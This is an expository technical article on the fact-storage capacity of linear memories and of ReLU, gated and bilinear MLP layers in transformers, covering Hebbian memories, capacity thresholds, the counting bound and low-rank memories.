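# How many facts linear, ReLU, gated and bilinear MLP layers can store per parameter

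## What it means for a layer to store a fact

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. When it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the answer comes from its weights, or parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most such models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptron layers (MLPs). Attention layers carry information between positions in the text, and MLPs then transform the vector at each position separately. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work that often found factual knowledge in the MLPs, as a map from certain input vectors to certain output vectors. A layer's capacity is the largest number of these input-output pairs it can store with a given number of weights.

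The problem is older than language models, since engineers were already storing pairs of vectors in matrices in the 1970s. It matters again because the MLPs in language models have changed. Earlier ones applied a simple nonlinear function to each hidden unit, while most current ones multiply hidden units together, and it is not obvious how either choice affects memory. A plain matrix with no nonlinearity stores facts fairly well, so it is the natural baseline.

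### Keys, values and argmax decoding

Suppose a model stores the capitals of France, Japan and Kenya. It represents each word or name by an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers. The embedding of the question (here, the country) is the key, and the embedding of the answer (the capital) is the value. A fact set is a map $f$ that assigns one of $M$ values to each of $N$ keys. The assignments need not be true, so a map that sends France to Tokyo is also a fact set.

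A layer $F$ receives a key $k_i$ and returns an output vector, also of $d$ numbers. To read off an answer, take the inner product of that output with each of the $M$ value vectors, call the results scores, and pick the value with the largest one. This is argmax decoding. The layer stores the fact set if the right value wins for every key:

$$\langle F(k_i), v_{f(i)}\rangle > \langle F(k_i), v_j\rangle \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and all } j \neq f(i).$$

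The margin of a fact is the score of the correct value minus the highest score of any wrong value, so a layer stores a fact set exactly when every margin is positive. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLPs are Hebbians* that this condition matches what a language model does at its output. The model turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which preserves their order, so the most probable word is the one with the highest score.

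In a two-dimensional example, the keys are France $(1, 0)$, Japan $(0, 1)$ and Kenya $(-0.6, -0.8)$. The values are Paris $(1, 0)$, Tokyo $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and Nairobi $(-0.5, -0.87)$, spaced evenly around the unit circle. The layer is the $2 \times 2$ matrix whose columns are the Paris and Tokyo vectors, so it maps France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo exactly. It maps Kenya to $(-0.2, -0.69)$, which is not the Nairobi vector, but the scores are $-0.2$ for Paris, $-0.5$ for Tokyo and $0.7$ for Nairobi. Nairobi has the highest score by a margin of $0.9$, so the layer stores all three facts with four weights.

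Like the example, most of the theory takes the keys and values as given and adjusts only the matrix. In a real model, the key is whatever vector the earlier layers produce when a text mentions France, and the value is a direction that later parts of the network read as "Paris". Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, treat these vectors as "global quantities": many parts of the network use them at once, so one memory in the network cannot reshape them for its own task. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) adds the more practical reason that fixed embeddings isolate storage and retrieval from the rest of the architecture. Most theorems also assume isotropic embeddings, meaning that keys and values are drawn at random with no preferred direction, for instance uniformly from the unit sphere. Embeddings in trained language models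 do have preferred directions, so a result for isotropic vectors needs a separate check before it is applied to trained models.

### The four layers

| Layer | Output for key $k$ | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear memory | $Wk$ | $d^2$ |
| ReLU MLP | $B\,\max(0, Ak)$ | $2md$ |
| Gated MLP | $B\,(Ak \odot \sigma(Gk))$ | $3md$ |
| Bilinear MLP | $B\,(Ak \odot Gk)$ | $3md$ |

The matrix $W$ is $d \times d$, $A$ and $G$ are $m \times d$, and $B$ is $d \times m$, where $m$ is the hidden width. The operator $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The counts leave out bias terms, which are few by comparison.

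Each hidden unit of a ReLU MLP takes the inner product of the key with one row of $A$, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and adds that multiple of one column of $B$ to the output. A gated MLP has two inner products per unit. One passes through a nonlinear function $\sigma$, called the gate, and then multiplies the other. SwiGLU, which Garcia and colleagues name as the type used in modern language models, has $\sigma(z) = z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$. In a bilinear MLP the gate is linear, so each hidden unit is a product of two linear terms. The output is still a nonlinear function of the key, because doubling the key quadruples the output.

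Because gated and bilinear MLPs have a third matrix, they have fewer hidden units than a ReLU MLP with the same number of weights. With $d = 1{,}000$ and 12 million weights, a ReLU MLP can have 6,000 hidden units and a gated or bilinear one only 4,000. A comparison at equal width therefore favors the gated layer, which has 50% more weights. A linear memory cannot make use of that many weights. It can be written as a product of two matrices, $BA$, with $2md$ weights and no nonlinearity between them, but the product is still a single $d \times d$ matrix, so increasing the width $m$ beyond $d$ adds weights without adding any new maps.

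An MLP's weights can be trained by gradient descent or constructed, meaning written down or solved for in closed form. Constructions matter here because they come with proofs of what the MLP can store. When a trained MLP fails to store a fact set, the cause may be the training rather than the MLP's capacity.

### How more than d facts share d dimensions

At most $d$ nonzero vectors in $d$ dimensions can be exactly perpendicular, so a linear memory could store at most $N = d$ facts if its keys and values had to be perpendicular. Far more vectors fit if they can overlap slightly. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) gives a short proof of the standard lemma that $M$ unit vectors with pairwise inner products of size at most $\xi$ exist whenever $d \geq 6\log(2M)/\xi^2$.

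In the proof, a coin flip sets each coordinate of each vector to $+1/\sqrt{D}$ or $-1/\sqrt{D}$. The inner product of two of these vectors is a sum of $D$ independent terms, each of size $1/D$ and zero on average, so by Hoeffding's inequality it exceeds $\xi$ in size with probability at most $2e^{-D\xi^2/2}$. There are fewer than $M^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair fails is below $M^2 e^{-D\xi^2/2}$, which is at most $1/(8M)$ for the stated $D$. The coin flips therefore produce a suitable set nearly every time, which proves that one exists. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) makes the same point for random vectors generally, that near-perpendicular sets of exponential size are typical in high dimension. For a million vectors with inner products of at most 0.2 in size, about 2,200 dimensions suffice.

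A memory can exploit this in a very simple way. The Hebbian memory is the linear memory whose matrix is the sum of the outer products of each value with its key, $W = \sum_j v_{f(j)} k_j^\top$. Query it with a stored unit-length key and the output splits in two:

$$W k_i = v_{f(i)} + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle k_j, k_i\rangle\, v_{f(j)}.$$

The first term is the right answer. The sum is cross-talk, the part of the output that comes from the other stored facts. It is zero if all the keys are perpendicular. For random keys, each coefficient in the sum has magnitude about $1/\sqrt{d}$.

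Suppose $d = 1{,}000$ and $N = 10{,}000$, with a different value for each key. The cross-talk is a sum of about ten thousand value vectors with small coefficients of random sign. Its length is about $\sqrt{N/d} \approx 3.2$, while the right value vector has length 1, so the output is mostly noise. But the noise is spread over a thousand dimensions, so its inner product with any one value vector is only about $\sqrt{N}/d = 0.1$, and the right value scores close to 1. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats the wrong scores as independent Gaussians in a heuristic argument. Under that assumption, the largest of the roughly ten thousand wrong scores is about $0.1 \times \sqrt{2\log N} \approx 0.43$, well below the right value's score.

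### Exact recall and ranking

Much of the apparent disagreement about capacity comes from confusing two quite different demands one could place on a memory.

Exact recall requires $Wk_i = v_{f(i)}$ for every key. This gives $Nd$ equations in the $d^2$ entries of $W$, which for generic vectors have a solution only when $N \le d$. In the two-dimensional example, the equations for France and Japan fix all four entries, so the output for Kenya is already determined. The Hopfield network, the classical memory model of 1982, has a related requirement that each stored pattern reproduce itself under the network's dynamics. It can store about $0.14d$ patterns, a figure that Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) quote in *Factual recall in linear associative memories* for contrast with their own problem.

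Ranking requires only that the right value score highest. Each fact then imposes inequalities instead of equations, and an output can satisfy them even when it is far from its target. Nichani and colleagues credit this change to decoding from a fixed list of values with raising the capacity of a linear memory from order $d$ to order $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Giorlandino and colleagues attribute the $d^2$ to the free entries of the matrix and the logarithm to the need for every fact to beat all the competing outputs. Barnfield and colleagues proved that the threshold is $d^2 = 2N\log N$ for isotropic Gaussian embeddings. At $d = 1{,}000$, that limiting formula gives about 46,500 facts, compared with 1,000 for exact recall.

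Ranking is the right criterion for a layer whose output is used directly to choose a word. It is less clearly right for a layer in the middle of a network, where later layers also receive the cross-talk. Those later layers may need the right value to lead by a large margin, or they may be able to use it even when it doesn't rank first. Barnfield and colleagues also study this looser criterion. They find that when $N$ grows in proportion to $d^2$, without a logarithmic factor, no matrix ranks every right value first, but a matrix can still keep the right values near the top of the list.

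### The counting bound

Dugan et al. and Garcia et al. both give a short argument for an upper limit on how many facts any memory can store, however well designed.

Fix the keys and values. Each of the $N$ keys can go to any of the $M$ values, so there are $M^N$ different fact sets. Now take any kind of layer with $P$ weights of $b$ bits each. It has at most $2^{bP}$ different settings. Under argmax decoding each setting gives one answer per key, and hence stores at most one fact set. If the layer is to be able to store every fact set, it needs at least as many settings as there are fact sets:

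$$2^{bP} \ge M^N, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad bP \ge N\log_2 M.$$

With $b$ fixed, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to $N \log M$, whatever function the layer computes.

A memory that falls ten bits short of $N\log_2 M$ has $2^{10}$ times fewer settings than there are fact sets, so it misses more than 99.9% of them. The requirement therefore applies to typical fact sets, not just the worst cases. Knowing that every key has a different value reduces it only modestly. For $N = M = 10{,}000$, there are $N!$ one-to-one fact sets, and the requirement falls from about 133,000 bits to about 118,000.

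The bound also shows that the number of facts a layer can store per parameter depends on how many values each key can take. Dugan and colleagues work out two extremes. If each key can take any of $N$ values, $P$ weights hold at most order $P/\log P$ facts; if each value is a single yes or no, they can hold order $P$. The second memory stores more facts, but each fact contains less information. The two can be compared in bits per parameter, which is the information in the stored fact set divided by the number of weights. For a fact set with no restrictions, this equals $N \log_2 M / P$.

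Training does not minimise the number of errors directly. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Nichani and colleagues prove a version of the bound for this loss that also covers memories too small for all the facts. Draw each key's value independently and uniformly from the $M$ possibilities. A learner sees the whole fact set and writes down a memory of $B$ bits, from which it must later produce a probability for every value given any key. Number the keys from the most to the least frequent, and let $p(x)$ be the frequency of key $x$. With logarithms to base 2, the expected loss is at least

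$$\log_2 M \cdot \sum_{x > \lceil B/\log_2 M\rceil} p(x).$$

(The form above follows from the proof. The theorem as printed starts the sum one key earlier, which would rule out zero loss even for a memory of exactly $N \log_2 M$ bits.) The memory can hold at most $B$ bits of information about the fact set, and because the values are independent, the information about the individual facts adds up to at most $B$. The loss on a key is at least $\log_2 M$ minus the information about its value, which is itself at most $\log_2 M$. The best strategy is therefore to use the $B$ bits on the most frequent keys and guess on the rest.

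Suppose there are 10,000 facts, each with 1,024 possible values. Each fact then takes 10 bits, for a total of 100,000. A layer needs at least 12,500 weights to store them at 8 bits per weight, roughly a $112 \times 112$ matrix, and at least 50,000 at 2 bits per weight. A layer that can store only 60,000 bits can hold 6,000 of the facts, and if all keys are equally frequent, its loss cannot fall below $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ bits per query. If frequency instead falls off as one over the rank, the 4,000 rarest keys make up about 5% of queries and the floor drops to about 0.5 bits, so a layer much too small to store every fact can still score almost perfectly on ordinary text.

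### What counts as memory

Two families of results seem to break the bound, but only because of how they count storage. The first counts weights without counting the bits in each one. Some networks memorise $N$ labels with only about $\sqrt{N}$ weights, but Nichani and colleagues note that each weight then needs about $\sqrt{N}$ bits, so the total is again of order $N$. Their own Hebbian memory needs far less precision. With high probability all its margins are at least $1/2$, and rounding every entry of the matrix to a multiple of some step below $1/(8d)$ changes a margin by less than $1/4$, so every fact is still recalled correctly. This takes order $\log d$ bits per weight, which is not quite constant but is close to how real networks operate.

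Facts can also be stored in the embeddings. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) consider $N$ subjects with $R$ relations each (birthplace, occupation and so on). They prove that if the embeddings can depend on the facts, a one-layer transformer needs an embedding dimension of only $6R\log N + 1$ and an MLP whose width is of order $R \log N$. In their construction, each subject's vector already contains its $R$ answers, and the MLP only selects the one that the question calls for. Trained networks behaved similarly. When the researchers froze the MLP and re-initialised the subject embeddings appropriately, the MLP worked on new facts without retraining, which a layer that held the old facts could not have done. This moves the information into the embeddings without shrinking it, since $N$ subject vectors of about $6R\log N$ numbers each make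 order $NR\log N$ numbers for $NR$ facts.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern by experiment in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* They searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn a random fact set perfectly, for sets of 45 to 49,920 facts. The weights outside the embedding table had to grow only as $(\log N)^2$, but the table itself grew with $N$. A parameter count should therefore include everything that training can adjust to suit the facts. If the keys and values are fixed, only the layer's own parameters need counting, but this leaves out real networks' ability to adjust their keys and values as well.

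### What is left for a nonlinearity to improve

The counting bound holds for any function of the key, so no nonlinearity can store $N$ facts with fewer than order $N\log M$ weights at fixed precision. A plain matrix already reaches that rate for one-to-one fact sets with isotropic embeddings. At the threshold $d^2 = 2N\log N$, with as many values as facts, it holds $1/(2\log 2) \approx 0.72$ bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues summarise measurements on whole language models, which found about 2 bits per parameter in one study and 3.6 in another. These figures differ in the constant, and the differences are large enough to matter for the cost of a model.

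Logarithmic factors also matter, at least in proven bounds. According to Garcia and colleagues, the guarantee for an earlier MLP construction differs from the optimum by a factor of $\log^{11} N$, which is larger than $N$ for any realistic $N$.

At fixed $d$, a linear memory's capacity is limited by its $d^2$ parameters, whereas an MLP can store more facts by adding hidden units while the embeddings stay the same size. The number of facts a linear memory can store per parameter also depends on which facts they are. Nichani and colleagues warn that when many keys share a value, as when a memory maps cities to countries, its capacity can fall to as little as $d$.

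## The capacity of a linear memory

At the threshold $d^2 = 2N\log N$, the best matrix uses $2\log N$ weights per fact, or about 21 when $d = 1{,}000$. The Hebbian memory is much easier to write down but needs four times as many weights to store the same facts, up to slowly varying factors. Both constants depend on the typical size of the largest of many random scores.

### Signal and cross-talk in the Hebbian memory

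Number the values so that key $k_i$ belongs with value $v_i$. In the Hebbian memory, the score of value $j$ for key $i$ is then

$$s_{ji} = v_j^\top W k_i = \sum_l \langle v_j, v_l\rangle \langle k_l, k_i\rangle.$$

For unit-length vectors, the correct score ($j = i$) is 1 plus cross-talk, and a wrong score is cross-talk alone. The wrong score includes two extra terms, $\langle v_j, v_i\rangle$ and $\langle k_j, k_i\rangle$, which are negligible when $N$ is much larger than $d$. Both kinds of score are then roughly Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt{N}/d$, and their means are 1 for correct scores and 0 for wrong scores.

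Nichani and colleagues proved a rigorous version of this in Theorem 1 of their paper. If the fact set is one-to-one, the embeddings are uniform on the unit sphere, and $d^2$ is at least $N$ times a certain power of $\log N$, then with high probability the Hebbian matrix stores every fact. To prove this, they consider one key and one wrong value at a time. The correct score minus the wrong one has mean 1 and variance of about $2/d + 2N/d^2$. This difference is a polynomial of degree 4 in the random vectors, so a standard inequality for such polynomials bounds the probability that it is negative. Adding up these probabilities over all $N(M-1)$ pairs completes the proof. The fact set has to be one-to-one because every other key mapped to the wrong value being compared would add noise of variance $1/d$ instead of $2/d^2$.

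The inequality for polynomials is general but loose, and using it raises the logarithm to the fourth power. The proof also requires $d$ to exceed a constant times $\log^4(NM/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. For $N = M = 10{,}000$ this would require more than 100,000 dimensions, so the theorem establishes how capacity grows but can't be used to estimate the size of a real memory.

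Starting from $W = 0$, one step of gradient descent on the correlation loss, $-\sum_i v_i^\top W k_i$, gives a positive multiple of the Hebbian matrix, because the gradient is $-\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$. This scaling doesn't change which value scores highest.

### Why the Hebbian constant is 8

It helps to measure all scores in units of their standard deviation, $\sqrt{N}/d$. Wrong scores are then standard Gaussians, and correct scores are Gaussians centered on $d/\sqrt{N}$. The largest wrong score for each key is about $\sqrt{2\log N}$. But there are also $N$ correct scores, one per key, and the unluckiest is about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ below the average. If every fact is to survive, the average correct score has to make up for both:

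$$\frac{d}{\sqrt N} > 2\sqrt{2\log N}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad d^2 > 8N\log N.$$

Barnfield and colleagues prove that the Hebbian memory works above this line. They estimate the chance that a given wrong value scores higher than the correct one as about $e^{-d^2/4N}$. There are roughly $N^2$ such comparisons, so the total chance of failure vanishes once $d^2/(4N)$ exceeds $2\log N$. They also remark that the constant cannot be smaller for this matrix. Giorlandino and colleagues get the same constant from a heuristic calculation that treats all the scores as independent, and it fits their simulations.

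Most of these parameters are needed only for a few bad cases. For a typical key, the correct score is close to its average and only has to beat the largest wrong score, which requires $d/\sqrt N > \sqrt{2\log N}$, or $d^2 > 2N\log N$. When the ratio $d^2/(N\log N)$ is between 2 and 8, the Hebbian memory recalls all but a vanishing fraction of its facts. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $N = 20{,}000$ the ratio is about 5, and the Gaussian approximation predicts a few dozen wrong answers. That would be acceptable for many purposes. A memory that must recall every fact can do much better by correcting those few dozen errors.

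### The exact threshold

Barnfield and colleagues proved a capacity threshold for embeddings whose coordinates are independent Gaussians of variance $1/d$, with as many values as keys. With probability tending to one as $N$ and $d$ grow, some matrix stores every fact if $d^2/(N\log N)$ stays above 2, and no matrix does if the ratio stays below 2, even if the matrix is chosen with knowledge of all the keys and values.

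Giorlandino and colleagues point out that the threshold is the same for Gaussian keys and values with any full-rank covariance matrices, not just isotropic ones. Such vectors are linear transformations of isotropic vectors, and $W$ can absorb the transformations. The result applies only to the best $W$, because the plain Hebbian matrix doesn't adjust for these transformations. Real embeddings may also not be Gaussian.

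Barnfield and colleagues prove that a ratio above 2 is enough by repairing a Hebbian memory. They set aside a small share of the $d$ coordinates and build an ordinary Hebbian matrix on the rest. This matrix gives all but at most about $N/\sqrt{\log N}$ facts a margin above some small number $\gamma$. For each remaining fact, they add the outer product of its value and key in the reserved coordinates, weighted by $2\gamma$ minus its current margin, which raises the margin to about $2\gamma$.

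The repair adds only a little cross-talk, because few facts need repair and the main block alone determines which ones do, so the reserved coordinates are still random vectors independent of which facts failed.

The proof reserves $d/(\log N)^{1/8}$ of the $d$ coordinates. This share goes to zero as $N$ grows, but very slowly. It is still 74% at $N = 46{,}500$, and $\log N$ would have to reach $10^8$ for it to fall to a tenth. The construction therefore proves that good matrices exist but is not a practical way to find one, though ordinary training does find them in experiments.

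To prove the impossibility half, suppose some $W$ stored every fact. Then every difference $v_i^\top W k_i - v_j^\top W k_i$ would be positive, and so would any sum of these differences with positive coefficients. Barnfield and colleagues show that below the threshold, some choice of positive coefficients makes the sum zero for every $W$, so no such $W$ exists.

The coefficients come from a least-squares linear fit of the values to the keys. Let $\hat v_i$ be the fitted map's output for key $k_i$. The fit satisfies $\sum_i \hat v_i k_i^\top = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$. So if each key's coefficients add up to one, the whole sum cancels when, for every key $k_i$, the weighted average of the wrong values equals $\hat v_i$.

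The fitted vector $\hat v_i$ has length about $\sqrt{d/N}$, while a random value vector has a component of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in that direction. An average as large as $\hat v_i$ must therefore include values whose components are about $d/\sqrt{N}$ standard deviations above zero. A set of $N$ Gaussian vectors is likely to contain some that extreme only if $d/\sqrt N < \sqrt{2\log N}$, that is, $d^2 < 2N\log N$. This first choice of coefficients makes the sum nearly zero, and the last part of the proof shows that small changes can cancel the remainder while keeping every coefficient positive.

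### How the best matrix differs from the Hebbian one

Giorlandino and colleagues derived the same constant by a different method, which also describes what a matrix at the limit looks like. They work with the load, $\alpha = N\log N/d^2$, so the threshold of 2 becomes a load of $1/2$ and the Hebbian limit a load of $1/8$. A simple count explains why capacity depends on this ratio. For a fixed matrix and random embeddings, the correct value for a given key scores highest with probability $1/N$. If the keys were independent, all $N$ would succeed with probability $N^{-N} = e^{-N\log N}$. The matrix has $d^2$ entries that can be adjusted to make them all succeed, so the limit should come where $N\log N$ is some fixed multiple of $d^2$.

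The keys are not independent, because they share the same list of values. The researchers therefore study a decoupled problem in which each key has its own freshly drawn list of wrong values. They use the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, to calculate the fraction of the space of matrices that stores every fact. As the load rises, the set of successful matrices shrinks to a narrower cone, and it is empty at a load of $1/2$. They conjecture that the original problem has the same limit, and the theorem of Barnfield and colleagues confirms this for full matrices.

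Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices with $d = 150$ at loads of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2, and rescaled each so that its wrong scores had variance 1. At every load, the wrong scores still followed a standard Gaussian, as they do in a Hebbian memory, so training had changed only the correct scores. Below capacity, the correct scores sat in the right tail of the Gaussian and varied much less than the wrong scores. The calculation likewise predicts that, to leading order, every correct score of a typical solution takes the same value, just high enough to exceed the largest wrong score, which is about $\sqrt{2\log N}$.

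This explains the factor of four. At $d = 1{,}000$ the Hebbian limit is about 13,200 facts. At that limit, the average correct score is 8.7 in units of the noise, while the largest wrong score for a typical key is about 4.4. Only the facts with the most unfavorable noise need the extra margin. The best matrix evens out the correct scores, so at that matrix's limit of about 46,500 facts, their average only has to exceed 4.6. Halving the required average score, relative to $\sqrt{\log N}$, quarters the required $d^2$.

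### Slow convergence

Matrices of ordinary size store noticeably more than the limiting formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues trained matrices on the cross-entropy loss with a very small penalty on large weights, and varied the load at each of seven dimensions. Near capacity, a matrix needs ever larger weights to reach a low loss, so they took the peak in the size of the weights as a sign of where the transition lies. The peaks came at loads above $1/2$ and moved down only slowly as $d$ grew. They conjecture that the threshold is

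$$d^2 = N\,(2\log N - 3\log\log N + \ldots),$$

where the omitted terms are small compared with $\log\log N$. The 3 comes from a simplified model that replaces the correlated directions $v_j k_i^\top$ by independent Gaussian vectors. Their fit to the seven peaks gave 2.97.

Giorlandino and colleagues instead searched for the largest number of facts that training could store without error, for $d$ from 24 to 512. A straight-line fit of the load against $1/\log d$ for $d \geq 180$ extrapolates to $0.50 \pm 0.01$. They attribute the slow convergence to the maximum of $N$ Gaussians, which approaches $\sqrt{2\log N}$ slowly. For 46,500 variables the formula gives 4.64, while the median of the maximum is about 4.17. This can't be the whole explanation, because the square of the maximum is $2\log N - \log\log N$ to the same order, which supplies only one of the three $\log\log N$ terms in the conjecture.

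The correction is large at realistic sizes. At $d = 1{,}000$, the conjectured formula without its unknown terms gives about 66,700 facts, 43% more than the 46,500 given by the limiting formula. Because the limiting formula underestimates the linear baseline, comparisons with other kinds of layer at moderate $d$ should use measured capacities of linear memories where possible.

### Capacity in bits

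The conversion to bits per parameter is simple arithmetic on these thresholds, and not a result from either paper. With as many values as keys, the figure is

$$\frac{N\log_2 N}{d^2} = \frac{\alpha}{\log 2}.$$

The best matrix stores 0.72 bits per parameter, as given earlier, and the Hebbian one stores about 0.18 at $\alpha = 1/8$. Counting only one-to-one fact sets lowers the best matrix's figure to 0.65 at $d = 1{,}000$, though this difference disappears as $N$ grows. The finite-size correction raises the figure instead. With 66,700 facts, the same matrix would hold about 1.07 bits per parameter.

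A memory that only has to keep the right value on a shortlist can store more facts, but about the same number of bits. Barnfield and colleagues study a criterion under which the correct score must beat the average of the top fraction $r$ of wrong scores, which guarantees that the right value is itself in the top fraction $r$. They derive that a matrix can achieve this for all but a vanishing share of keys as long as

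$$\frac{N}{d^2} < \frac{1}{(1+q^2)\,\Phi(q) + q\,\varphi(q)}, \qquad q = \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(1-r))}{r}.$$

Here $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and distribution function of a standard Gaussian, and $q$ is the average of that Gaussian over its top fraction $r$. For $r = 1\%$ the limit is about $0.123\,d^2$, or 123,000 facts at $d = 1{,}000$. Narrowing a value down to 1% of the list gives $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, so the memory holds about 0.82 bits per parameter. For $r = 10\%$ it stores twice as many facts, about 246,000, but each gives only $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, so the total is again about 0.82 bits per parameter. Loosening the criterion mostly lets the memory store more facts with less detail about each.

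### Hidden width without a nonlinearity

Without its nonlinearity, a ReLU MLP is the single matrix $BA$, which has rank at most $m$. Every $d \times d$ matrix of rank at most $m$ can be factored this way, so for $m < d$ a two-layer linear network has the same capacity as a matrix of rank at most $m$.

Nichani and colleagues prove a version of their Theorem 1 for this case, which requires $md$ to be at least $N$ times a power of $\log N$. The number of facts therefore still grows in proportion to the number of weights, up to logarithmic factors. They fill $A$ with random Gaussian weights and store the facts in $B$ by the Hebbian rule, using the $m$ hidden activations as keys.

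Random directions are not the best choice, however. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a strength, its singular value. Giorlandino and colleagues start from the full Hebbian matrix and keep only the $m$ strongest pieces. Let $\kappa = m/d$, and let $E_\kappa$ be the share of the total squared strength that these pieces hold. Dropping the others reduces the average correct score from 1 to $E_\kappa$. It also reduces the variance of the cross-talk by a factor of $E_\kappa$, and therefore its standard deviation by only $\sqrt{E_\kappa}$. The ratio of signal to noise falls by $\sqrt{E_\kappa}$, and the load that the memory can carry falls by $E_\kappa$. With a repair step like the one for full matrices, the critical load is

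$$\alpha_c(\kappa) = \frac{E_\kappa}{2} = \frac12\int_{x_\kappa}^{2} \sigma^2\,\frac{\sqrt{4-\sigma^2}}{\pi}\,d\sigma.$$

The singular values of a large random matrix follow the density $\sqrt{4-\sigma^2}/\pi$ on the interval from 0 to 2, and $x_\kappa$ is the value that a fraction $\kappa$ of them exceed. The formula gives about 0.31 for $\kappa = 0.25$, 0.45 for $\kappa = 0.5$ and 0.50 for $\kappa = 1$. The paper prints 0.46 for $\kappa = 0.5$, but the integral comes to 0.447. The strongest quarter of the pieces holds 62% of the squared strength and the strongest half holds 89%, so halving the rank reduces the capacity by only about a tenth.

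Only half of this result has been proved for the original problem, in which all keys share one list of values. Giorlandino and colleagues prove that a rank-$m$ matrix can store every fact at any load below $\alpha_c(\kappa)$, but their proof that no such matrix can at higher loads covers only the decoupled problem. The argument of Barnfield and colleagues doesn't supply the missing half, because it applies only to loads at which no matrix of any rank can store every fact. For $\kappa = 0.5$, the true limit could in theory lie anywhere from 0.447 to 0.5. In experiments, trained low-rank memories reached the same loads in both versions of the problem, which suggests that the lower figure is right.

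The table converts these loads into facts and bits at $d = 1{,}000$, using the limiting formulas. The two-layer rows count all $2md$ weights of $A$ and $B$.

| Linear memory, $d = 1{,}000$ | Weights | Critical load | Facts | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian matrix | 1,000,000 | 0.125 | 13,200 | 0.18 |
| Best matrix | 1,000,000 | 0.500 | 46,500 | 0.72 |
| Two layers, $m = 1{,}000$ | 2,000,000 | 0.500 | 46,500 | 0.36 |
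| Two layers, $m = 500$ | 1,000,000 | 0.447 | 42,000 | 0.64 |
| Two layers, $m = 250$ | 500,000 | 0.311 | 30,200 | 0.90 |
| Two layers, $m = 100$ | 200,000 | 0.157 | 16,200 | 1.13 |

Narrow memories store fewer facts in total than a full matrix, but they store more per weight when their width is below about $0.41d$. As $\kappa$ shrinks, the largest singular values all approach 2, so $E_\kappa$ approaches $4\kappa$ and the capacity approaches $1/\log 2 \approx 1.44$ bits per weight. This limit assumes that $m$ still grows in proportion to $d$, so it is unreliable for a width of one or two.

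Part of the difference comes from redundancy in the two-layer form. Multiplying $B$ by any invertible $m \times m$ matrix and $A$ by its inverse leaves the product unchanged, so $m^2$ of the $2md$ weights add no capacity. Not counting them, the memory with $m = 1{,}000$ returns to 0.72 bits per free parameter, while the one with $m = 250$ rises only from 0.90 to 1.03. The remaining advantage of narrow memories comes from keeping only the directions in which the Hebbian matrix is strongest.

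Transformers commonly use $m = 4d$, which gives an MLP eight million weights at $d = 1{,}000$. Without a nonlinearity, hidden width beyond $d$ adds no capacity, so this MLP could store only as many facts as a single matrix, 46,500, at 0.09 bits per weight.

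## Fact sets that a linear map cannot store, and what a nonlinearity changes

With nonlinear hidden units, an MLP can gain capacity from width beyond $d$. It can also store two kinds of fact set that a linear memory fails to store even at sizes far below the limit set by its number of weights. In one kind, many keys share a value, and in the other, each key is the sum of a subject and a relation.

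### How many weights a layer can use

Each output coordinate of an MLP is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so adding a hidden unit lets the layer compute new maps only if that unit is not a weighted sum of the others. The layer's feature count, $n$, is the largest number of hidden units that can be independent in this sense. With $n$ features and $d$ outputs, $nd$ coefficients determine the map, and any weights beyond that number are redundant.

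Without a nonlinearity, every hidden unit is a weighted sum of the key's $d$ coordinates, so $n = d$. In a bilinear MLP, the hidden unit $(a \cdot k)(g \cdot k)$ expands into products of two coordinates, $k_i k_j$. There are $d$ squares and $d(d-1)/2$ mixed products, so $n = d(d+1)/2$. With the activation $z^q$, the features are the $\binom{d+q-1}{q}$ products of $q$ coordinates, or roughly $d^q/q!$ when $d$ is large. These counts treat a polynomial as a linear function of its monomials, as *Polynomial threshold functions, hyperplane arrangements, and random tensors* (2018) does. Many theorems about linear maps therefore also apply to polynomial layers, with monomials in place of coordinates.

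Non-polynomial activations have no such limit. The function $\max(0, a \cdot k)$ has a crease along the plane $a \cdot k = 0$, and units whose creases lie elsewhere can't add up to a function with a crease there, so every ReLU unit with a new crease is a new feature. The SwiGLU gate is not a polynomial either, so MLPs that use it also have no limit. For a given fact set, at most $N$ features are needed, because $N$ features that are independent on the stored keys already allow exact recall.

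| Hidden units | Feature count $n$ | $n$ at $d = 100$ | Useful parameters $nd$ at $d = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $d$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| Bilinear | $d(d+1)/2$ | 5,050 | 505,000 |
| Activation $z^3$ | about $d^3/6$ | 171,700 | 17.2 million |
| Activation $z^4$ | about $d^4/24$ | 4,421,275 | 442 million |
| ReLU or SwiGLU | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The bilinear ceiling is rarely a practical problem. At $d = 100$ and the common width $m = 4d$, a bilinear MLP has 120,000 weights, less than a quarter of the useful maximum. At a width of 5,050, it has enough hidden units for one per product of coordinates, so it can compute every quadratic map, and making it wider does not let it compute any others. It then has 1.5 million weights, about two thirds of them redundant.

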